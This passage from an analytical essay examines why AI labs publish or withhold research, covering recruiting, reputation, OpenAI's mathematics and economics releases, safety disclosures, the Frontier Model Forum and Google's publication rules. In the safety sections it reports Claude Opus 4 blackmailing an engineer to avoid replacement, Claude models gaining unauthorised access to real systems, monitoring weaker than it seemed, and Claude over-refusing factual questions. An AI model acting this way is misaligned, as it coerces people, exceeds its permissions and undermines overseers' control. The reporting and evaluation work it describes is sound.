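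LeCun was competing with Apple for staff, so he had an interest in saying this. But Apple seems to have reached the same conclusion. In early December its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, told a conference in Barcelona that Apple would start to publish. The aim was to attract and keep talented researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016).

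Apple's first paper, on training AI with simulated images, came out later that month. Reisinger (2016) notes in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* that the researchers had submitted it on 15 November, so Apple had begun to change its policy at least three weeks before the announcement.

This case separates recruiting from reputation fairly well, since few people choose a phone because its maker publishes conference papers, and Salakhutdinov made his announcement to potential recruits. It doesn't show how much openness those recruits required. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) also gives recruitment as the most likely motive, but leaves open whether Apple would publish many of its findings or only those it considered safe to disclose. A company may be able to satisfy researchers by publishing a small part of their work.

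### What scientists give up in order to publish

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, the economist Scott Stern (2004) tried to measure how much pay researchers sacrifice for this freedom. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral posts and looking for long-term jobs. Stern's main data came from 66 people who had received 164 offers between them, according to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Williams (2015). He recorded each offer's salary and whether the employer allowed researchers to publish, encouraged it, and let them continue their existing projects.

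Stern compared offers made to the same person. Comparing different people would be misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. The invented offers below show the problem.

| | Offers with the right to publish | Offers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger scientist | $100,000 and $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Weaker scientist | $50,000 | $60,000 and $60,000 |
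| Average of all three offers | $83,333 | $80,000 |

Each scientist would give up a sixth of their salary to publish, yet the jobs that allow publishing pay more on average. Stern found a similar pattern. Science-oriented jobs seemed to pay slightly more when he ignored who had received each offer, though the difference could have been chance, but they paid less when he compared each person's own offers. Williams puts the discount at about 20 per cent, though the estimate of −0.19 on a logarithmic scale is closer to 17 per cent. The result was similar when Stern left out university jobs.

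Scientists may value openness more than the pay discount suggests. A company that takes part in open science may do better research and pass some of the gain on to its scientists, which would hide part of what they give up.

The cost of secrecy also depends on why scientists want to publish. Williams points out that Stern's study doesn't rule out career concerns, since a public record of good papers helps scientists find their next job. If researchers enjoy open science, a secretive lab has to compensate them for as long as they stay. If they want proof of their ability, a job at a famous lab may serve almost as well, and someone who has earned enough to retire may not need any proof.

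Suppose a secretive lab employs 1,000 researchers at an average of $1 million a year. If they would all accept 17 per cent less in return for the right to publish, secrecy costs the lab about $170 million a year in pay, more than the $100 million that Dario Amodei said some algorithmic secrets were worth. But Stern's biologists earned ordinary salaries, and AI researchers, who earn much more, may not give up the same percentage. If each would give up only $15,000, secrecy costs the lab $15 million a year.

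### Has money replaced the right to publish?

Some AI researchers still care about publishing. Google DeepMind staff have complained about tighter rules on it. In June 2026, The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging researchers not to work for big technology companies. He wanted academics to publish more open research because frontier companies were releasing less of theirs.

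Yet secretive labs don't seem short of applicants. In July 2026 The Information described a constant line of young PhDs around OpenAI's booth at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. People who attend an academic conference probably care more about papers than most engineers do, and these PhDs were queuing to meet a company where very few people publish often. The queue doesn't show how many of them would accept a job there, or how much more OpenAI would have to pay them because it publishes so little.

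Sutskever's career is some evidence that labs can recruit without publishing. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within three months, when it had about ten employees and had published no research. But he was already famous for published work, including a 2012 paper that helped start the boom in neural networks. A founder without that record might have found it harder to recruit for a lab that didn't publish.

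Closed labs can also offer a great deal of money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although a Meta executive disputed this. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal that also gave Google a licence to the technology of his start-up, Character.AI. But The Information reported in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI.

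Such sums probably pay mostly for a researcher's skills rather than for secrecy. Rival labs will bid for someone who can make large training runs cheaper, whether or not those labs publish. Meta itself published its detailed study of reinforcement learning a few months after Altman's remark, so large offers didn't come only from labs that had stopped publishing.

A better measure of the cost of secrecy would be the difference between two offers to the same person. Suppose a researcher can earn $5 million a year at a lab that forbids publishing, or $4.5 million at an equally well-equipped lab that allows it. Secrecy costs the first lab up to $500,000 a year for that researcher. Comparing its offer with a $300,000 university salary would greatly exaggerate the cost, because the university also has far fewer chips. AI researchers often receive several offers, so an economist could repeat Stern's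 survey with them.

Recruiting was probably a major reason for openness in the 2010s, when companies had to persuade academics to leave universities. That reason is weaker now that closed labs can offer high pay, huge computing budgets and access to the most capable models.

### OpenAI's mathematics papers

A lab can attract recruits by giving them credit for their work or by impressing them. Researchers get credit from papers that name them and explain enough for other experts to judge what they did. To impress people, a lab only needs to show results. A lab that publishes striking results without explaining its methods is probably trying to improve its reputation, even if it also hopes to reach potential recruits.

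OpenAI has repeatedly announced mathematical results from models it hadn't yet released. After it announced a gold-medal olympiad score in July 2025, The Decoder reported criticism that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's architecture, training data or costs. The following summer, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI presented new results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra, and put the cost of finding all the solutions at roughly $2,000 at the rates it charges customers. It released Astra a few weeks later, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the results in its coverage of the launch. Anthropic and Google were advertising mathematical advances too.

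The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fell into 372 families of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Many of the proofs had computer-checkable versions, and OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

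Before the release, OpenAI had sought advice from mathematicians, many of whom were already angry. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had signed a statement criticising AI companies' rush to solve famous problems. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI's response to this statement prompted the creation of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI had proposed an external advisory board, but the mathematicians instead set up an independent group, which doesn't accept payment for its work.

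AGMAI asked mathematicians how labs should release mathematical results produced by AI and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) then asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers couldn't use, warning of a "two-tier system" in which labs got ahead of everyone else. AGMAI also wanted labs to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

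OpenAI said it had followed the group's advice on how to present its results, but it refused to stop the testing that produced them. Its reason, quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), was that evaluating internal models helps it develop tools for mathematics and other sciences faster.

The inequality explains why such a release is attractive. A proof can be complete and useful to mathematicians while revealing almost nothing about how to train the model that found it. The lab gets publicity without helping rivals much, and the model does most of the writing. Recruiting in LeCun's sense explains much less, because papers written by a model don't build a researcher's publication record, though they might still attract people who want to work with the strongest model.

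However, OpenAI didn't do everything it could to look good. It disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which let readers see that most attempts had not produced a publishable result. It also released some proofs without computer-checkable versions, warning that they could have problems, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, as Retraction Watch reported. Mathematicians also wanted to see the results once they existed. AGMAI objected to the secret testing but wanted labs to release significant results responsibly.

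The fact that the model is closed is weak evidence of lasting secrecy. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of the model's training to 28 August, less than six weeks before the manuscripts appeared, and OpenAI said it was working towards a responsible release. It had publicised Astra's results shortly before customers could use that model. This timing is consistent with advertising, but a lab may also need those weeks for safety tests.

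### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

If labs publish partly for their reputation, they should also be reluctant to publish findings that make them look bad. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported allegations from four people familiar with the matter that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about releasing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as the jobs it could replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises the allegations.

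At least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left. One, Tom Cunningham, resigned in September 2025 and now works at METR. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

OpenAI replied that its economists still published rigorous analysis. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* also describes a memo that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote after Cunningham left. Kwon argued that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems.

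If the allegations are true, this case makes the motives unusually easy to distinguish. Competition is a poor reason to hide a forecast of job losses, since it wouldn't help a rival train a better model. Recruiting would favour publication, because economists also build careers on papers. That leaves reputation, including OpenAI's standing with governments that might regulate it. P in the inequality is negative when a finding harms the lab's image, and this harm can outweigh the benefits of publishing even if rivals gain nothing.

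OpenAI has since published research on job disruption. In April 2026 its economists put 18 per cent of American jobs at relatively higher near-term risk of elimination, Morningstar reports, although they thought reorganisation or expansion was more likely than outright losses in that group. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating AI's long-run impact.

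OpenAI's willingness to publish a figure of nearly one job in five suggests that it doesn't hide all bad news. But the study also argued against gloomier forecasts, so it is the sort of research on job losses that OpenAI's critics would expect the company to allow. Its publication can't show whether OpenAI held back less reassuring work.

OpenAI could also avoid unwelcome findings by steering its economists towards other questions, without blocking any papers. In *The “How” and “Why”*, the economists explain that they choose their topics starting from a strong belief that AI is transformational. Setting priorities is not improper, and Kwon's memo can be read as doing only that. But a researcher who wanted to study job losses might experience the same instruction as censorship. A finished paper that OpenAI had refused to release, with the reviewers' comments, would be much stronger evidence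 than anonymous accounts of how guarded the company had become.

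## Why do labs publish safety and interpretability research, and what do they hold back?

Safety researchers study their own labs' models, so their findings can embarrass an employer more directly than OpenAI's economic research on how AI might affect jobs. Labs still publish a lot of safety research, including some that makes them look bad.

### What the labs have promised

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important, and promised to encourage other developers to adopt safety research. It didn't give competition as a reason to publish less, but cited it along with safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4 five years later.

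Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of safety research from capabilities research. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science", which includes interpretability, tests whether those methods work. Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

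By 2024, however, Anthropic was telling Albergotti that it withheld such findings for competitive reasons. Both reasons lead to the same policy, so the policy can't show which matters more to the company. Anthropic said it redacted METR's November 2026 assessment because the details could accelerate other developers, an explanation that is just as ambiguous.

Anthropic also told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all its safety research. Its current promise, in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is narrower. The company publishes regular reports on the catastrophic risks from its models but removes sensitive details, such as those about its training methods and the organisations it works with. A risk report has to explain how a lab trained and monitored a model, so it can contain capability secrets even though its purpose is safety.

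Outsiders know about Google DeepMind's publication policy mainly from the press. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company's six-month embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers said the company was especially reluctant to release papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than other models. They also said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might seem hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security weaknesses. If the former researchers are right, Google DeepMind doesn't exempt safety papers from its restrictions.

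### Why publish safety research at all?

Labs might publish safety research because rivals can't make much money from it, because they benefit when rivals' models are safer, or because it makes them look responsible. Any of these motives would lead a lab to publish regularly, but what it held back would depend on the motive.

A lab that cares only about what rivals gain should publish safety work freely unless the work also makes models more capable. A lab that wants safer rivals should also explain its methods in enough detail for others to use them. Its reasons could be selfish, since a serious accident at one company might bring strict regulation for all of them. A lab that cares mostly about its image should publicise good results and withhold bad ones.

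### The blackmail disclosure

In May 2025, Anthropic published an alarming test result about Claude Opus 4 on the day it launched the model. The system card described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic had designed the test to leave it few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. Claude threatened to expose the affair in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values.

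Anthropic also reported that when Claude had control of a computer, instructions to take initiative and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, it sometimes locked them out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic said this behaviour reached "concerning extremes", but some readers thought it was a feature the company wanted.

The press coverage was unflattering. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", didn't mention that the scenario was artificial. No law required Anthropic to publish the result, and it had little commercial value to rivals. Outsiders could have run similar tests once the model was on sale, so silence might only have delayed the news, but a lab that buried bad results would still have withheld this one.

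A month later, Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent. Anthropic released the code, which other labs could use to test their models. A lab that wanted its rivals to be safer would do this, but the study also helped Anthropic's image by showing that the problem wasn't unique to Claude.

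The disclosure doesn't seem to have driven customers away. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. The company couldn't have been sure of this beforehand, so it may still have taken a risk. It may also have expected candour to reassure the customers and officials it most wanted to impress. Publishing the blackmail result is therefore good evidence that Anthropic doesn't publish only flattering findings, but it can't show that the company was indifferent to its reputation.

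### Disclosures that were harder to avoid

Anthropic made a more damaging disclosure in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet.

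Anthropic reported three incidents in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found a fourth in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious, and found no other incident as serious.

This disclosure is weaker evidence of voluntary openness than the blackmail result, because Anthropic notified the organisations concerned and any of them could have gone public. METR was also about to receive some of the records.

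Anthropic still tried to influence what people concluded about the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the incidents on the faulty setup rather than on misaligned goals, a letter it later walked back. Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better, but argued that it had done many other things for safety at substantial commercial cost, including its long reports and system cards. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were costly but thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases.

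*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses several further admissions from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had left unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, which could teach them to hide their intentions. Other labs can check their own training for the same mistakes, but this knowledge is unlikely to help them build a more popular product. The admissions therefore fit the idea that Anthropic wants its rivals to be safer. Anthropic also had less to lose by publishing them than it might have, because METR was reading the internal version of the report and would have noticed if the public one had been much more reassuring.

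Anthropic also lets its staff publish gloomy opinions. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research there, adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) from a document he had written for colleagues about a month earlier. The essay reveals no valuable method, so its publication mainly shows that Anthropic will tolerate some bad publicity.

### Can rivals use what the labs publish?

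A lab that wanted its rivals to be safer would publish instructions for reducing risks as well as warnings about them. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers at AI companies study one another's papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how to train and monitor models more safely. But these documents seldom contain enough detail for another company to reproduce the work on its own systems and see whether it helps.

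The lack of practical detail in risk reports counts against the idea that labs publish mainly to make their rivals safer. A lab that writes a 100-page risk report could add more of this detail with relatively little extra effort. But the missing detail often concerns training, so a lab might want its rivals to be safer and still refuse to reveal how it trains its models.

Labs published more usable safety methods when they had less to lose. In December 2022, Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and is then trained further on an AI's judgements of which answers follow the principles best. The paper explained both stages and included the principles. Anthropic had not yet released Claude to the public, so the loss from helping competitors (λG in the earlier inequality) was small, as it was for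 DeepMind when it published Chinchilla.

Anthropic still publishes a long constitution for Claude but reveals much less about how it trains its current models to follow it. Competitors can therefore read what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, but have to work out for themselves how to achieve it.

### What staff say about unpublished work

Most evidence about withheld safety research is anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of its safety work was unpublished. He had seen more work on practical risks, such as hate speech and self-harm, than on theoretical ones. Some of that work is probably too routine for a paper, and describing some of it could help people evade safeguards.

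Later that summer, an outside safety researcher published accounts from a few current and former staff at the labs, most of them anonymous. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that getting permission to publish had become harder over the years and was particularly hard if you were "publishing a problem without also publishing a solution". This resembles the memo that OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote after Tom Cunningham resigned from the economics team. But another former employee said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems until OpenAI disbanded it in 2024, had mostly been free to publish.

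Anthropic staff gave more favourable accounts. In late 2023, a prominent member of its technical staff said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. In 2025, a senior researcher said staff were "generally very free to publish things". Teams still weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

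Much safety work may go unpublished because writing a paper takes effort. Suppose a safety team finds a small change in training that makes a model flatter users less. The team can add the change to the next model in a day, but a paper would take two researchers a month. If they would rather spend that month on the next problem, the result stays unpublished even though nobody wanted to keep it secret. The researcher who gathered the accounts thought such ordinary reasons probably explained most unpublished safety work.

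The accounts are too few to show how much research the labs withhold, and people who agree to talk about restrictions may be unusually bothered by them. The accounts do suggest that obstacles to publishing vary between teams at the same company, so an average for a whole lab could hide much of that variation.

### What METR saw in October 2026

The evidence about one withheld set of examples is better, because outsiders read the version that included them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. They made small changes after hearing from the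 company but kept their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples included in the internal version but left out of the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

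In this case, leaving out evidence made Anthropic look better. Competition is a poor explanation, since knowing where Anthropic's monitoring fell short wouldn't help another lab build a more capable model. Security is more plausible, because an attacker, or a future model with access to the text, might learn from examples of what the monitoring had missed. But Anthropic would also have had reason to remove those examples to avoid embarrassment.

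Anthropic's treatment of the review helps distinguish these motives a little. Anthropic let Jurkovic and colleagues tell the public that the monitoring was weaker than it seemed, while the examples stayed private. This is consistent with a concern for security, whereas a company determined to hide weak monitoring would have vetoed the review or removed that conclusion. But a veto would have looked terrible if it had become public, so the choice is only moderate evidence of good faith.

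In March 2026, METR had already reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 using a fuller version of the report and other non-public evidence (METR, 2026). Such reviews help the public most when reviewers can at least describe how the private evidence changed their minds.

### When safety research also improves models

Some safety research is commercially valuable, so a lab might withhold it for the same reason it withholds a training trick. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Core views* that alignment capabilities research is often "economically valuable", and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of post-training that rewards a model according to people's judgements.

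Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of RLHF in a joint 2017 paper, as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to specify. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI used it to train models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A technique from safety research had done more for users than making the model over 100 times bigger. OpenAI built ChatGPT with a similar method later that year.

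Anthropic maintains that RLHF was real safety research because later safety methods depended on it. But a lab that discovered an equally useful method today would have an obvious commercial reason to keep it secret.

Labs may have to choose between publishing and withholding research on scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check, often with help from other models. A business plan or a research proposal, for example, is harder to check than the answer to a mathematics problem. If a lab develops a reliable way to judge such work, it can use it to catch a model that is deceiving people, but also to train the model to write better proposals by rewarding good ones.

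OpenAI did publish an early method of this kind. In 2024 it described CriticGPT, a model that finds mistakes in ChatGPT's code. People who used it to review code did better than people without it 60 per cent of the time. OpenAI said it was starting to use similar models to help people rate ChatGPT's answers, so it published the research when the method was only beginning to affect its products. In its gpt-oss model card a year later, OpenAI said little about how it rewarded models during reinforcement learning.

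The commercial value of interpretability is less certain. In 2022, Anthropic published a study of induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. Capabilities research drew on the safety lab's work later that year, when researchers at Stanford and elsewhere tested for this ability while designing H3, an alternative to the standard transformer. The test showed what rival architectures couldn't do, and the researchers changed their design to fix that weakness.

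But there is little public evidence that interpretability research has made a leading commercial model much more capable, and Anthropic kept publishing it. The company may think that outsiders' contributions to the field are worth more than the occasional benefit to a competitor. If its publication decisions depend on commercial value, we would expect it to publish a larger share of its alignment science than of its alignment capabilities research, though both count as safety. Anthropic is vague about training and publishes many interpretability papers, which fits that prediction, but a proper test would also need a count of what it hasn't published.

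### Sharing with rivals but not the public

Labs also exchange some safety information privately, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry set up in 2023. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional hearing that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information voluntarily, after the Forum spent about a year working out its scope with their experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

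The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards), security weaknesses and improved safety protocols. It gave no figures, so the scale of the exchange is unclear. The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership and to develop resources too sensitive to publish.

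Comparing who receives a piece of information can help show why a lab restricts it.

| Information | Who receives it | Likeliest reason for the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Collections of jailbreaks | Other members of the Forum | Attackers could use them |
| The examples missing from Anthropic's August risk report | METR | Security or embarrassment |
| Details of training methods | Sometimes evaluators, but not rivals | Competition |

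A lab that gives a jailbreak to its competitors but not to the public can't be much worried that competitors will benefit. It must be worried about someone else, such as criminals, regulators or journalists. Sharing with an evaluator who has to keep the information from competitors suggests that the lab is worried about competitors benefiting.

Even a selfish lab can have reason to share with its rivals. Suppose each of the Forum's six members discovers ten jailbreaks that also work on the others' models. If they pool them, each gives away ten and receives 50. Publishing would give every member the same 50, but attackers would get them too. A selfish lab would therefore prefer the private exchange if it valued those 50 warnings more than the advantage it would gain from an embarrassing attack on its rivals.

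Commercial interests can also bring rivals together. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that trained models on their outputs. This protects all three from competitors outside the group.

Labs may keep safety methods from their rivals on legal advice, even when they would like to share more. Cotra writes that exchanging detailed information with a competitor is very difficult socially and legally, and that attempts to set up private programmes for sharing evidence have struggled. Companies that cooperate too closely can break antitrust law. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that companies would currently risk liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together. In a policy brief,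 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing.

Joint papers avoid some of these problems because everyone can read them. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta helped write a paper urging developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning. That October, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind showed that determined attackers could defeat 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Neither paper required a lab to reveal its own best methods, because the first made an argument and the second tested defences that were already public.

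OpenAI and Anthropic took a greater risk in August 2025, when they published the results of testing each other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, though OpenAI's own models made more mistakes. Each lab let a competitor look for weaknesses and publish them, but only in models already available to customers, so neither exposed an unreleased system.

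When labs share findings privately, the public can't tell whether they are withholding them to stop attackers or to protect their image. Whether a lab publishes a weakness after fixing it can help distinguish the two motives. Security researchers often keep a software flaw secret until the developer has repaired it and then publish the details, because attackers can no longer do much with them. Jailbreaks are harder to fix completely, and one that fails against a new model may still work on older ones. But if the Forum's members never publish even the weaknesses they have all repaired, fear of attackers won't explain the secrecy.

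## Do labs publish less when competition comes closer?

If labs keep secrets partly because they worry about what rivals gain, their publication rules should change when the competition does. The rules would have little to do with rivals if labs feared only attackers or embarrassment.

The earlier inequality suggests when closer competition would lead a lab to publish less. Suppose a paper on a new architecture would bring a lab $30 million in benefits and cost $1 million to write up. The lab should publish if it expects to lose less than $29 million to rivals by doing so. The numbers below are invented and in millions of dollars.

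| Lab's position | Rivals' gain (G) | Share at the lab's expense (λ) | Harm to the lab (λG) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead in research, no product to lose | 500 | 0.01 | 5 | Publish |
| Ahead in research, product under threat | 500 | 0.2 | 100 | Withhold |
| Behind in research, product on sale | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | Publish |

The leading lab stops publishing once it expects its own loss to exceed about 6 per cent of its rivals' gain (29 ÷ 500), even though the paper is the same. A lab that is behind risks little by publishing because the leaders probably know most of what is in its papers.

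A lab should therefore become more closed when its products start to earn money or a rival threatens them, and a lab that is behind should stay more open. The fairest test is to compare the same lab before and after such a change, because labs also differ in their founders, customers and governments.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google tightened its publication policy within three months of ChatGPT's launch. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 papers since 2019. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Google's executives declared a "code red" in December, and researchers working on language models soon found it harder to get papers approved. In February 2023, Dean told staff that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. The *Washington Post* reported this in *Google shared AI knowledge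 with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting.

Dean explained the rule by saying that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. He was speaking to staff, which makes this better evidence than a press statement, although he also needed to win over researchers who might resent the rule. Many viewers responded with cheerful emoji because they hoped the change would help Google regain its lead. Some researchers later left because of the restrictions.

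Google had kept publishing for years even though its papers helped rivals, including OpenAI, which had built on the transformer since 2018. But by late 2022 OpenAI had a product that might draw people away from Google's search engine, which raised λ in the inequality. Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher whom Google had laid off in January 2023, made a similar point in a blog post that April. He argued that publishing helps the whole field grow, but that in "wartime" a company also has to consider "how much your competitors' slice of the pie is growing".

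Google's reports on its own models also became less detailed. Its April 2022 paper on its PaLM model gave the number of parameters (540 billion), the number of training tokens (780 billion) and the share of data from each kind of source. Its May 2023 report on PaLM 2 omitted all three. Google was already using PaLM 2 in its chatbot, Bard, so Dean's rule would have allowed it to share the details. It may have been following OpenAI, which had left similar details out of its GPT-4 report two months earlier.

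Google can't have applied Dean's rule to all its research. Under that rule, work that never became a product would never have been published, but Google went on publishing many papers with no obvious connection to a product.

### The embargo of 2025

In April 2023 Google merged Dean's group, Google Brain, with DeepMind. Two years later the *Financial Times* reported on the combined lab's six-month embargo and tougher internal review. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher as telling the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now".

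Staff said some papers were never published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists among them papers with sensitive information about Gemini and papers with comparisons that made it look bad. A company might hide an unflattering comparison out of pride, but it also has more to lose once it has a product on sale. Before Gemini and Bard, Google would have lost few customers over a paper showing that a rival's chatbot was better.

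In its reply, which Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Google DeepMind didn't deny that the policy had changed. It said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

The remark about the transformer may exaggerate how closed Google had become. Google published TurboQuant, a method for compressing a model's memory, in the same month as the *Financial Times* report. In November 2025 Google Research, a separate division, presented a new architecture called Hope. Google hasn't said that Gemini uses either, so both papers are compatible with a rule of withholding whatever Gemini depends on. Reviewers can only hold back a paper if they recognise its importance, and in 2017 Google didn't know how valuable the transformer would become.

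Google's competitive position has changed several times since ChatGPT's release, so it is possible to test whether its publication rules loosen when it falls behind. The account of its position from late 2022 onwards draws on Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026).

| Period | Google's position | Publication rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | A leader in research, with no chatbot on sale | Researchers encouraged to publish |
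| Early 2023 | Behind OpenAI in chatbots | Papers only after products |
| April 2025 | Catching up | Six-month embargo on strategic papers, tougher review |
| Late 2025 | Briefly ahead, with Gemini 3 | No reported change |
| Mid-2026 | Behind OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese labs | No reported change |

Kahn (2026) reports in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* that by June 2026 Google's best models often ranked outside the top five, behind some from the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax. If a lab's rank decided how much it published, Google should have relaxed its publication rules by then. But Google still had products to protect, so λ may have stayed high. Large companies also find it easier to add rules than to remove them, and Kahn's sources at Google DeepMind described a bureaucratic culture.

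In September 2026 Google launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum where researchers from inside and outside the company can discuss big questions about advanced AI (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The institute aims to make academic research accessible to the public, but Google could do that without letting its researchers publish more about Gemini.

Outsiders might not hear about a change in a lab's publication rules. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes staff protests against a non-disparagement agreement that many at Google DeepMind's London office had to sign to get their jobs. The agreement covers criticism rather than research papers, but it may discourage people from revealing which papers the company has blocked.

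Google has kept its publication rules even though they may have made recruiting harder. Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026, Nolan reports, citing the data company Zeki. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But of those who left in the past year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI, which also keep their methods secret. Money, morale and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public probably mattered more than the rules.

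A change of leadership may soon provide better evidence. Dean left Google in August 2026, and Demis Hassabis handed over daily control of Google DeepMind. If their successors keep the restrictions, it will be harder to attribute them to either man's preferences.

### Meta's review of its research papers

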